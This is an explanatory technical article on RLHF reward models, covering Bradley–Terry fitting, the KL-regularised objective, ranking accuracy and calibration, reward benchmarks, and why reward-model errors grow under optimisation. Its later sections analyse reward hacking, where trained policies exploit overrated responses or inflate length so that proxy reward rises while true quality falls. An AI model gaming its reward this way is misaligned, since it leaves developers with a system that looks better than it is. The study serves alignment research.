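# Reward-model accuracy and mode-seeking in preference-based alignment

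## Preference data, reward models and the objective the methods share

Preference-based alignment is the stage of training in which developers adjust a language model using people's judgements about which of two responses is better. It comes after pre-training, which teaches the model to continue text from the web and other large collections, and usually after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example responses. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a second model, the reward model, to the judgements, then train the language model to give responses that the reward model scores highly. The score is an imperfect proxy for the quality people want, and training pushes the language model towards whatever scores well, including responses that the reward model overrates. Training can also narrow the output to a few kinds of response,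 a tendency called mode-seeking. Both problems are easiest to see in the mathematical objective that the main methods share.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses an example to show why pre-training is not enough. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pre-trained model Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush and then continues with state governors, executive orders and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has had full post-training, answers in two sentences and stops.

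### Collecting comparisons

Example answers alone are not enough to teach a model such behaviour. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares Lambert's title, explain that good examples are expensive and that for qualities such as tone, harmlessness or creativity there is rarely one correct answer to imitate. People find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one, so an annotator sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one.

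Their example comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that the officeholder may change and that the user should check a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. This one choice doesn't show whether the annotator preferred it for the correct name, the caution or the extra length, so the reason has to be inferred from many other comparisons.

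Companies buy much of this data from specialist vendors. Lambert describes a smaller contract of about $500,000, in which the vendor follows detailed written instructions and delivers weekly batches over about six weeks. The buyer expects to discard a larger share of the early batches. Some annotators rank several responses at once. According to *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023), developers often reduce these rankings to pairs of a chosen and a rejected response, which discards how far apart the two were. Language models now also supply many of the labels. Lambert reports that academic work finds these labels about as good as human ones for preference training, while the leading laboratories still treat their human data as a competitive advantage.

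The choice of pairs also limits what a model can learn from them. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, notes that the rejected responses may come from the current model, an earlier version of it, an adversarial generator or human writers. If the rejected responses are all obviously bad, the model may learn format and coarse refusals but little about subtle truthfulness. If the two responses in a pair are nearly equal, labels become noisy and expensive. Annotators also lean towards longer answers, certain formatting, agreement with the user's beliefs, and responses that open well, though none of these preferences is in their instructions.

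### From comparisons to a score

As a toy example, suppose a prompt has only four possible responses, A, B, C and D, with true rewards of 1, 1, 0 and −1. True reward here means the quality people actually want.

The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns rewards into choice probabilities. Write r(y) for the reward of response y. The probability that an annotator prefers y to another response y′ is

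P(y beats y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A and B have equal rewards, so each wins half the time. A beats C with probability 0.73 (a reward gap of 1) and D with probability 0.88 (a reward gap of 2). Under this model, even a clearly bad response like D is chosen over A about 12 times in 100.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains the formula with a model of how annotators choose. Each response has a fixed reward that nobody observes. The annotator perceives this reward with some random noise added and picks the response with the larger perceived reward. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail), the model gives exactly the sigmoid in the formula.

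The assumptions are strong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four:

- preferences are transitive;
- a single number per response determines them;
- only the difference between two rewards matters;
- comparisons are independent, with no effect from who does the comparing.

Preference data often violate the Bradley–Terry model's assumptions. Suppose half the annotators always prefer a brief answer and the other half always prefer a thorough one. The model then gives both answers the same reward, as it would if every annotator were indifferent, and so treats a real disagreement about values as noise.

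Fitting a reward model means running the formula backwards, from choices to rewards. Developers usually take a pre-trained language model, remove the layer that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and put in its place a small layer that returns one number for a prompt and response. They then adjust the parameters until the choices in the data are as probable as possible, which is the method of maximum likelihood. In practice they minimise the average, over all comparisons, of

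loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss is 0.69 when the two responses in a pair have equal scores. It drops to 0.13 if the chosen response leads by 2 and rises to 2.13 if it trails by 2, so the pairs that the reward model gets badly wrong influence training most. Liu and colleagues point out that when the final layer is linear and the rest of the network stays fixed, training the reward model is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two lists of features. For a model the size of LLaMA 7B, each list has 4,096 entries. Lambert adds that most developers go through the data only once to avoid overfitting.

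The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding the same number to every score for a prompt leaves each predicted choice unchanged. Rewards of 1, 1, 0 and −1 fit any set of comparisons exactly as well as 11, 11, 10 and 9. Zhao proves the general case in one line. If r(x, y), the reward of response y to prompt x, becomes r(x, y) + c(x), then c(x) cancels in every difference. Comparisons therefore determine rewards only up to a constant per prompt, and a raw score of 11 on one prompt against 1 on another is no evidence that the first response is better. The scale of the rewards does matter. Doubling all four would raise A's chance of being preferred to C from 0.73 to 0.88, and the comparisons could contradict that.

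The fitted score is the proxy reward. In the running example, it matches the true reward on A, B and C but gives D a 3 instead of −1. Fitting can easily leave such an error uncorrected when D is rare. If the language model produces D once in a thousand responses, only about one pair in 500 contains it.

### The objective and its solution

Given a prompt, a language model defines a probability distribution over responses. Researchers call the model being trained the policy (π) and the model before preference training the reference policy (π₀). In the example, responses A, B, C and D have probabilities of 0.40, 0.40, 0.199 and 0.001 under π₀.

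The obvious aim would be to maximise the expected reward. But that puts all the probability on the top-scoring responses, however odd they are and however little the reference favoured them. Liu and colleagues warn that a policy under this aim may exploit the weaknesses of the reward model instead of improving. The usual remedy is a penalty on distance from the reference, which developers measure with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

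KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π₀(y)), with the sum over all responses y.

The divergence KL(π‖π₀) is the average of log(π/π₀) over responses sampled from π. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. A policy that always answers A has a divergence of log(1/0.40), or 0.92, and one that always answers D has a divergence of 6.9. If any response has nonzero probability under π but zero probability under π₀, the divergence is infinite. Reversing the arguments gives a different quantity, KL(π₀‖π), and this difference affects mode-seeking.

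With the penalty, the objective becomes

J(π) = (expected reward under π) − β · KL(π‖π₀).

The positive coefficient β sets how strongly J penalises departure from the reference policy. In training, developers average J over many prompts. Zhao gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy close to the kind of text that the reward model was fitted on and whose language is known to be decent, and it limits how far optimisation can move the policy.

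The objective has an exact solution. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, derives it by turning the whole of J into a single divergence. Start by writing both terms as one average:

J(π) = Σ π(y) · [r(y) − β · log(π(y) / π₀(y))].

Since r(y) equals β · log exp(r(y)/β), the bracket is −β times the logarithm of π(y) divided by π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β). That last product looks like a probability distribution over responses, except that it does not sum to 1. Let Z be its sum over all responses, and divide by it:

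q(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Now q is a proper distribution, and substituting it gives

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π‖q).

The policy appears only in the second term. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when its two arguments agree, so the best possible policy is q itself, and the best possible value of the objective is β · log Z. (Zhao arrives at the same q by calculus, with a Lagrange multiplier for the condition that probabilities sum to 1.)

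This q, the tilted target, is the reference policy reweighted towards high reward. Raising a response's reward by β multiplies its odds against any other response by e, about 2.7. A very large β leaves q almost equal to the reference, while a β close to zero concentrates q on the highest-scoring responses among those with nonzero probability under the reference. The arbitrary constant in the reward does not affect q, because adding c to every score multiplies both the weights and Z by exp(c/β), and the factor cancels.

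For the true reward at β = 1, the weights are 0.40 · e = 1.087 for both A and B, 0.199 for C and 0.001/e = 0.00037 for D. Dividing each weight by their sum, Z = 2.374, gives the last column below.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Proxy reward | Tilted target for the true reward, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.400 | 1 | 1 | 0.458 |
| B | 0.400 | 1 | 1 | 0.458 |
| C | 0.199 | 0 | 0 | 0.084 |
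| D | 0.001 | −1 | 3 | 0.00015 |

Expected true reward rises from 0.799 under the reference to 0.916 under the optimum, at a divergence of only 0.051, so the objective is 0.865. The optimum still answers C one time in twelve because, at β = 1, moving all its answers to A and B would add more divergence than reward. A policy that split its answers evenly between A and B would earn a reward of 1 at a divergence of 0.223, for an objective of 0.777, which is worse than the 0.799 from not training at all. D almost disappears from this target, but it would not if the rewards came from the proxy.

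### Three ways of training towards it

Nobody can compute q for a real language model by listing responses, because Z is a sum over every possible text. The methods in use differ mainly in how they avoid computing this sum.

In policy-gradient training, the policy samples responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an update makes responses that beat some baseline more likely and the others less likely. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard algorithm of early RLHF, a further network usually estimates the baseline, and a clipping rule limits the size of each update. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops that extra network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, often about eight, subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In both algorithms, developers can subtract the KL penalty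 from the reward. Both need only a number for each response, which doesn't have to come from human judgements. Murphy explains that much training in mathematics and code now uses rewards that a program computes by rule, either by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running unit tests. These rewards are imperfect proxies too, since wrong reasoning can lead to a right answer and a test suite covers only the cases its writers thought of.

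Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, removes the need for a separate reward model. It inverts the formula for q. If a policy is the tilted target for some reward, one can recover that reward from the policy and the reference, up to the usual constant per prompt. Developers can then put the recovered reward into the Bradley–Terry formula and fit the policy directly to the comparisons, much as they would fit a reward model. In its basic form, DPO requires no sampling from the policy during training. Its drawback, in Murphy's view, is that it can learn only from preference data, whereas policy-gradient methods accept any reward.

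Distribution matching trains the policy to reproduce a stated target, often q itself, by reducing some measure of the distance between the two. If that measure is KL(π‖q), minimising it is equivalent to maximising J, by the identity above. The method becomes different when developers choose another measure, such as KL(q‖π), which heavily penalises a policy for leaving out responses that the target contains. Murphy suggests that this choice can keep a model from losing its diversity and some of its earlier abilities. However, because q depends on the reward, a policy that matches q exactly still reproduces the reward's errors.

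## What it means for a reward model to be accurate

The proxy reward in the running example has A, B and C right and D badly wrong. Researchers usually sum up such errors in one number, ranking accuracy, which is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the better response the higher score. Write r for the true reward, r̂ for the proxy and 𝒟 for the distribution from which the pairs come. Then

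accuracy = P( r̂(y) − r̂(y′) has the same sign as r(y) − r(y′) ), with (y, y′) drawn from 𝒟.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines accuracy relative to a stated distribution of pairs. A percentage alone does not specify that distribution, and changing the distribution can greatly change the percentage.

### Accurate on which pairs?

A and B have equal true rewards, so only the other five pairs have a correct order. The proxy orders A–C and B–C correctly but gets A–D, B–D and C–D wrong, because it scores D highest. Its accuracy on these pairs is 99.4% when both responses are sampled from the reference policy, which almost never produces D, and 40% when each pair counts equally.

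Now suppose training changes the policy so that it gives answers A and B 45% of the time each, and C and D 5% each. The same proxy is 49% accurate on pairs sampled from this policy, slightly worse than chance, even though its scores have not changed. Ranking accuracy is therefore defined only for a specified distribution of pairs.

In policy-gradient training, a reward model's accuracy matters on pairs of the policy's own responses to the training prompts, and these responses change as the policy learns. Benchmarks use fixed prompts and responses, mostly from other models. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* warns that accuracy measured on such data may mislead when the prompts or responses differ much from those in training. Accuracy can differ even between subjects. *DualEval* (2026) compared a public reward model with human votes and found that the model picked the response voters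 preferred in 70.8% of mathematics pairs but only 57.3% of coding pairs. The samples held 120 and 195 pairs, respectively, so each figure could be off by several points. The same definition of accuracy applies to the implicit rewards of a DPO-trained policy.

### Score gaps and calibration

Accuracy depends only on the order of two scores, while training also uses the distance between them. Suppose A and B are equally good, and a reward model gives A, B, C and D scores of 5, 1, 0 and −1. It correctly orders all five pairs that differ in quality, so its accuracy is 100% however those pairs are weighted. But it scores A four points above B, so at β = 1 its tilted target makes A about 55 times as likely as B.

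*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a widely used benchmark for reward models, includes a subset called Ties that tests how reward models score prompts with several correct answers. One prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, which has seven correct answers. Part of the score depends on whether every correct answer beats every incorrect one, and the rest on whether the reward gap between correct and incorrect answers exceeds the spread among the correct ones. A reward model that heavily favours "red" over "green" loses marks, even if it ranks both above "brown".

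A reward model is also calibrated if the Bradley–Terry probabilities implied by its score gaps match the observed win rates. For example, among all the pairs where it predicts 73%, the favoured response should win 73% of the time. Researchers usually summarise calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE), which *RewardUQ* (2026) sets out for reward models. To compute it, they group pairs by predicted probability, take the absolute difference between the predicted and observed win rates in each group, and average these differences, weighted by group size.

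Doubling every proxy score leaves accuracy unchanged but spoils calibration, because it makes the predicted probabilities too extreme. Calibration also depends on how often each pair appears. On the five pairs in the example, the original proxy's predicted probabilities are off by an average of less than half a percentage point when the reference policy generates the responses, and by 44 points when all five pairs appear equally often.

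In practice, accuracy and calibration often improve together. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports accuracies of 69.6%, 81.0% and 90.9% for three models on the original RewardBench, with calibration errors of 26.7%, 10.6% and 5.2% respectively. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, looked at many more models and found a strong but imperfect correlation between calibration and the RewardBench 2 score. The correlation was weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions, perhaps because one small slip makes an otherwise good answer wrong. Their test compares a reward model's confidence with how often its top choice is the correct response, so it can't show whether a predicted 73% matches a 73–27 split among people.

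### Annotator disagreement limits measured accuracy

Nobody can observe the true reward of a real response, so a benchmark needs labels, and people disagree about which response is better. Even a perfect reward model would therefore get a mediocre score. If it were tested against the choices of a single annotator who follows the Bradley–Terry model, it would match 73% of the choices on A–C pairs. On A–B pairs it would do no better than chance, and including them would bring its accuracy to 62% across all choices between two different responses from the reference policy.

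In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) hired 16 experts, all with at least a master's degree, to compare pairs of long research reports. At least three experts judged each pair. Across 5,651 comparisons, two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and the panel was unanimous on 57.8% of pairs. The choices were deliberately hard, because the researchers had already removed the weak reports and kept the two best for each question.

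The highest accuracy a scorer could achieve is at least 71.4%, the rate at which two experts agree, and may be higher. Lv and colleagues treat this figure as a practical upper bound. If every pair is either obvious to everyone or a pure toss-up, 71.4% agreement means that 57% of pairs are toss-ups, and the best possible scorer would match the majority label 71% of the time. If instead all pairs are equally hard and each expert picks the better report with probability 0.83, two experts would still agree 71% of the time, but the majority of three would favour the better report in 92% of cases, and a perfect scorer could match the majority that often. The agreement rate alone doesn't distinguish the two situations. Lv and colleagues' own trained scorer reached 65.7%, below either limit.

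Repeating the annotation on general preference data gives somewhat higher agreement. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that when people labeled pairs again without AI assistance, the new labels matched the original human labels 81% of the time in one comparison and 76% in another. The paper concludes that some preferences are ill-defined or not shared.

The choice of annotators also matters. *Whose Gold?* (2026) analysed 10,461 comparisons between six language models, each labelled by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. The two groups disagreed substantially on individual pairs, yet their labels ranked the six models identically. Most of the disagreement averages out with only six models, but the same amount would change the order of a ten-model leaderboard with probability 0.86. A reward model learns from the individual pairs, so agreement on a short leaderboard is weak evidence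 that the choice of annotators won't affect it.

Reward models also do worse on responses that annotators disagree about. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) measured the correlation between model scores and human ratings on 500 items. The correlation for the reward model INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B was 0.246 on all 500 items and 0.167 on the 375 with the most disagreement.

### What the benchmarks measure

RewardBench 2 avoids part of this problem by using responses that are right or wrong by stated criteria. A program checks whether responses follow precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter u. For mathematics, the developers picked candidate answers by majority vote and checked each by hand. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real users. Outside the Ties subset, the reward model scores four responses to each prompt and earns a point only if the single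 correct one ranks first. Random guessing therefore scores 25%, compared with 50% on a pairwise test.

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest score that Malik and colleagues reported, 84.1. It scored 98.4 on spotting off-topic answers but only 66.3 on precise instructions. A year later, *Skill-RM* (2026) still showed this 8-billion-parameter model well ahead of the 70-billion-parameter INF-ORM, which scored 76.5.

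Scores are higher on RM-Bench, which tests whether small errors or polished style mislead a reward model. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a version of the same Skywork model trained on 40 million preference pairs averages 96.0 overall and 93.5 on the hard split, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. An earlier model, LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, scored 92.4 on the easy split but 45.5 on the hard one, where it preferred the more elaborate wrong answer more than half the time.

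*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested generative reward models, which are language models that write an assessment and then name the better response. The best reached 93.4% on RewardBench 2, but this isn't comparable with 84.1 because the paper split each set of four responses into three pairs and dropped the Ties subset. A model that is right on 93.4% of pairs, with independent errors, would rank the correct response above all three wrong ones only 81% of the time. On two benchmarks that use human judgements, HelpSteer3 and PPE-Preference, the best scores were 79.9% and 69.8%. Part of that shortfall probably comes from disagreement among people, which better reward models can't remove.

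*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests more narrowly whether a reward model can pick the answer that suits a particular user. Each of its 2,830 pairs contains one answer that meets criteria tied to that user and one designed to avoid them. Human raters scored both kinds highly for factuality, relevance and helpfulness, but on the personal criteria the first kind averaged about 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5. Gemini-3-Flash had the highest accuracy in any of the three subject areas, at 75.94%.

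That figure measures personalisation less well than it seems to, because Ma and colleagues did not give the reward models any information about the user in the main test. The models could beat chance only where the user's wishes overlapped with what most people like. Adding the raw user history lowered accuracy, but first converting the history into explicit criteria restored accuracy and often improved it. Gemini-3-Flash also wrote both answers in every pair, which makes its first place harder to interpret.

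### Does a higher score give a better policy?

A higher benchmark score predicts better results when the reward model only selects among finished responses. In reinforcement learning, the score mainly separates poor reward models from decent ones and is much less reliable for choosing among the decent ones.

Best-of-N selection samples N responses from a fixed policy, scores them and returns the highest-scoring one, without any training. In the running example with N = 16, D appears in only 1.6% of batches. When it does appear, it wins because of the proxy's error, but in nearly every other batch the winner is A or B. The expected true reward rises from 0.80 to 0.97 despite this error. The responses still come from the reference policy, where the proxy is 99.4% accurate.

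Malik and colleagues tested best-of-16 with 113 reward models on seven tasks, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. They also trained policies by PPO with 17 reward models. Lai and colleagues and Ma and colleagues ran smaller tests of their own benchmarks. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, trained policies by GRPO with 17 reward models. They compared two benchmarks as predictors: their own, which covers ten cultures, and M-RewardBench, a translation of a general benchmark. In the table, r is a correlation and ρ is a rank correlation; 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

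| Study | Use of the reward models | Reward models | Link between accuracy and results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | Best-of-16 | 113 | r = 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | PPO | 17 | Rough signal for weak models, flat among decent ones |
| Zhang and colleagues, cultural benchmark | GRPO | 17 | r² above 0.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues, M-RewardBench | GRPO | 17 | r² below 0.1 |
| Lai and colleagues, HelpSteer3 | PPO | 7 | r = 0.366 |
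| Ma and colleagues | Best-of-16 | 6 | ρ = 0.257 |
| Ma and colleagues | PPO | 6 | ρ = 0.371 |

Only the first row has a large sample, and many of its 113 models share a base model or training data. The PPO experiments by Malik and colleagues started from Tülu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality, close to the 60.3 of a comparable DPO-trained model. This similarity may be partly an artefact, since the researchers reported the best checkpoint from each set of runs. A reward model that helped at first and did damage later would still look good.

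The model from which a reward model was trained had a larger effect. Some of the highest-scoring reward models were trained from Llama 3.1 Instruct, and policies trained with them did much worse, often no better than the starting policy, Tülu 3 8B SFT. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tülu 3 8B SFT share a pre-trained model and differ only in later training, so even a modest mismatch mattered. Results also fell when the reward model had been trained on prompts unlike those in PPO training. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of using that reward model directly. This seems sensible, though all these runs started from the same policy.

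Zhang and colleagues' result is the best evidence that accuracy can predict the outcome of reinforcement learning. Both comparisons used the same policies and reward models, and differed only in the benchmark. Accuracy on culturally specific pairs predicted performance on cultural tasks, but accuracy on the translated general pairs did not. This fits the point about distributions, since the pairs in the predictive benchmark were more like the eventual task.

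Other work also finds that general scores only weakly predict how well a policy will perform. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a weak positive correlation between reward-model accuracy and policy performance, and similarly accurate reward models produced different policies. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), larger reward models generally gave better policies, but higher RewardBench scores did not always. The developers traced much of the difference to particular weaknesses. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise the reward by making responses longer, while response length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter model.

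Lai and colleagues looked for such weaknesses in the reasons that generative reward models give. In one example, a user says that a presentation went terribly. The reward model correctly picks the sympathetic reply, but its stated reason is that the reply has a bulleted list. A policy trained on that judgement could learn to write lists. Two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had nearly equal accuracy on HelpSteer3, at 74.1% and 74.7%, but 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts and 59.0% of RRM-32B's were based on the wrong reasons. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed even as its reward kept rising.

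Counting a verdict as correct only if its reasons also match a reference explanation raised the correlation with training results from 0.366, the figure for plain accuracy, to 0.947. This difference depends heavily on one reward model, RRM-32B. Without it, the published figures for the other six models give correlations of 0.81 for plain accuracy and 0.90 for the stricter score. Even with all seven models, the sample is so small that a correlation of 0.366 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.9. The collapse with RRM-32B was still a real failure that could have been detected by checking reasons but not from plain accuracy. But the experiment doesn't establish that accuracy is usually such a poor predictor.

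One weakness of this check is that the same model, Gemini-3-Pro, wrote the reference explanations and judged whether the reward models' reasons matched them. Lai and colleagues compared its judgments with human ones on 53 cases and found good agreement, but all 53 came from a single reward model.

Ma and colleagues' correlations are even weaker evidence. Two random rankings of six models would reach a ρ of 0.371 or more about a quarter of the time, and 0.257 or more about a third of the time. Each reward model's accuracy was measured on hundreds of pairs, but the correlations still rest on only six models. Their policy was also very small, at half a billion parameters. These results can't support their claim that the benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a policy.

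More reward models would narrow these estimates, but plain accuracy would still count every misordered pair equally. Misordering two responses that the policy never gives does no harm, while a mistake like the one on D can ruin the policy once D becomes common. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) therefore proposes a harm-aware accuracy, which weights mistakes by their effect on training.

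## Why small reward errors grow under optimisation

The proxy in the running example scores one response too high, and the reference policy gives that response once in a thousand times. Under the reference policy, this raises the average proxy reward only 0.004 above the average true reward. Under a policy trained hard on the same scores, the gap can exceed 3. The reward model is the same in both cases, so the growth comes from optimisation.

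### A shortfall is not yet a decline

The usual argument for expecting this growth has three premises:

1. The proxy is wrong about some responses.
2. Optimisation moves probability towards responses with high proxy scores.
3. Overrated responses are more common among high scorers than among responses in general.

It follows that training raises the average proxy reward by more than it raises the average true reward.

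A reward model fitted to a limited number of noisy comparisons makes mistakes, and the training objective moves probability towards responses with high scores. A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, so selecting for high scores selects for both. If the errors are unrelated to true quality, this always favours overrated responses. It may not if the errors depend on true quality. For example, a reward model that gave every response exactly half its true reward would underrate the best ones, and training on it would raise the true reward twice as fast as the score. High-scoring responses would also not be overrated, on average, if each score were the expected true reward given all the evidence.

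Optimisation can lower the true reward even when the proxy reward is wrong only among its highest scores. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a simulation of this case, in which the proxy equals the true reward everywhere else. With best-of-N selection, the true reward eventually fell as N grew.

The three premises don't prove that it must fall. If training adds two points of proxy reward and one point of true reward, there is a shortfall, but the policy has still improved. For the tilted target, an exact formula separates the two outcomes. Let q be the tilted target for the proxy r̂, and let f be any quantity that varies between responses. As β decreases, the average of f changes at the rate

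d E_q[f] / d(1/β) = Cov_q(f, r̂),

where the covariance is over responses from q itself. Setting f to the proxy's error shows that the gap widens as long as error and proxy score rise together. Setting f to the true reward shows that training does harm only once better responses tend to get lower scores, among the responses that the policy now gives. The gap can widen for a long time before that happens.

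Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out a case where it never happens. Suppose the true reward and the error both follow normal distributions with mean zero, with variances a and b and covariance c. Among responses whose proxy score exceeds a high threshold m, the average true reward is approximately

m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

With a = 1, b = 0.25 and c = 0, the true reward is about 80% of the threshold, however high the threshold. The proxy overstates every gain, but the true reward keeps rising. The fraction is negative only if the error varies more than the true reward and tends to be larger on worse responses. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the fraction is −0.25, so each extra point of proxy reward lowers the true reward by a quarter of a point.

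### The example from no training to heavy training

In the running example, the true reward rises at first and then falls. The table gives the tilted target for the proxy at four values of β. A smaller β means a weaker penalty and so more optimisation.

| β | Probability of D | Average proxy reward | Average true reward | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.001 | 0.803 | 0.799 | 0 |
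| 2 | 0.003 | 0.875 | 0.863 | 0.017 |
| 1 | 0.008 | 0.934 | 0.900 | 0.061 |
| 0.5 | 0.062 | 1.093 | 0.846 | 0.313 |
| 0.25 | 0.788 | 2.574 | −0.576 | 4.97 |

Early on, most of the improvement comes from moving probability from C to A and B, which the proxy scores correctly. D also gains probability, but it starts too rare for this to matter much. D's proxy score is two points above A's, so the tilt multiplies its odds against A by e^(2/β). That factor is about 7 at β = 1, 55 at β = 0.5 and 2,981 at β = 0.25. Since the reference policy gives A 400 times as often as D, D stays rare until the factor nears 400, then quickly dominates.

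The true reward peaks at 0.906, near β = 0.78. When β is lower than this, the policy is overoptimised: the proxy reward keeps rising as β decreases, but the true reward falls. Measured curves for real reward models show the same pattern. Near β = 0.46, the policy becomes worse than the untrained reference, even though D makes up only 9% of its answers. The average proxy reward has risen to 1.15 by then, so a developer who watched only the proxy would see steady progress.

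The KL divergence gives little warning either. It is 0.43 at the point where the policy becomes worse than the reference, but 0.92 for a policy that always answers A and earns a perfect true reward of 1. The penalty depends on how far the policy moves from the reference, regardless of whether the reward model scores the policy's new responses correctly.

### Errors that are small everywhere and errors that are small on average

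If no score is off by more than a small ε, the errors do little harm at any β. Switching between the true reward and the proxy changes the objective of any policy by at most ε. The proxy may overrate its own best policy by up to ε and underrate the truly best policy by up to ε, so optimising the proxy loses at most 2ε in the true objective. *PoEM* (2026) uses this argument and adds a bound that is tighter for small errors. It shows that the KL divergence between the two optimal policies is at most ε²/(2β²), so the loss in the objective is at most ε²/(2β). With ε = 0.1 and β = 1, the loss is at most 0.005, compared with 0.2 from the simpler bound.

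These guarantees require a limit on the error for every possible response. In the example, the error on D alone makes ε equal to 4. Subtracting a constant from every score lowers ε to 2 without affecting the optimisation. The simple bound then allows a loss of 4, and the actual loss at β = 0.25 is 2.76. Developers can't check every response a language model might produce, so they can at best control the average error over some set of responses.

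An average error can grow when the policy changes, and the coverage coefficient limits how much. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, define it for a policy π as the expected ratio of policy to reference probability:

C = Σ π(y) · π(y)/π₀(y).

C equals 1 when the policy matches the reference and grows as the policy concentrates on responses the reference rarely gives. A policy that always answers A has C = 2.5, while one that always answers D has C = 1,000.

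Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, show how C enters. For a given policy, the proxy and true objectives contain the same KL penalty, so they differ only by the mean error over the policy's responses. Writing e(y) for the error, this mean equals the average of (π/π₀) · e over responses from the reference. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

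|mean error under π| ≤ √C × (root-mean-square error under π₀).

In the example, the root-mean-square error under the reference is 4 × √0.001, or 0.126. At β = 1, C is 1.14, so the bound allows a mean error of 0.135, and the actual mean error is 0.034. At β = 0.25, C is 620 and its square root is 24.9, so the bound rises to 3.15. The actual mean error is also 3.15, because the policy now puts most of its probability on the one response that the proxy scores wrongly.

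The same inequality applies if the reward model was trained on responses from several policies, with the mixture of those policies replacing the reference. Tang and colleagues also split the coefficient into a factor for prompts and a factor for responses, so a mismatch in prompts can enlarge the error before the policy changes. This may help explain why Malik and colleagues saw PPO results fall when the reward model had been trained on different prompts. The bound is hard to use as a safety check because it requires the error relative to the true reward, which pairwise labels don't directly reveal.

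### Low average error with high regret

Lowering the average error doesn't reliably prevent a bad outcome. Suppose D's reference probability, p, were one in ten million instead of one in a thousand. The root-mean-square error would fall a hundredfold, to 0.0013. In the tilted target, D becomes more likely than A and B combined when β drops below 2/log(0.8/p). That threshold would fall only by a factor of 2.4, from 0.30 to 0.13.

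The formula describes the best policy for the proxy, which training may never reach. A policy-gradient run that never samples D can't learn to prefer it, unless similar responses also score well and lead the policy there step by step. So a rare error may be safer in practice than the formula suggests, though more sampling makes training more likely to find it.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that some of this loss is unavoidable for any method that has only the reference policy and an imperfect reward model. They measure regret, the amount by which a policy's true reward falls short of a comparison policy's. For any such method and any coverage level C of at least 16 that the reference policy allows, they show that there is a true reward, a reward model and a comparison policy with coverage coefficient no higher than C for which

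regret ≥ ¼ · √C · (root-mean-square error under π₀).

So an error of 0.1 and a coverage coefficient of 400 can force a regret of 0.5. This is ¼ of the quantity that appears in the upper bound.

Suppose two responses each have reference probability 0.001, and the reward model scores both at 0.5, but one has a true reward of 1 and the other 0. Every other response has a true reward of 0, and the reward model scores it correctly. The root-mean-square error is only 0.022, but a method that relies on these scores alone cannot distinguish the good response from the bad one. Since either could be the good one, the method's expected true reward is at most 0.5 in at least one of the two cases, while a policy that always gives the good response earns 1. A better optimiser cannot fix this, because the missing information has to come from new comparisons.

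The theorem covers worst cases, and regret here means loss relative to a better policy, so the theorem does not imply that training makes the model worse than the reference. In the toy case, almost any use of the scores greatly improves on the reference policy, which earns 0.001.

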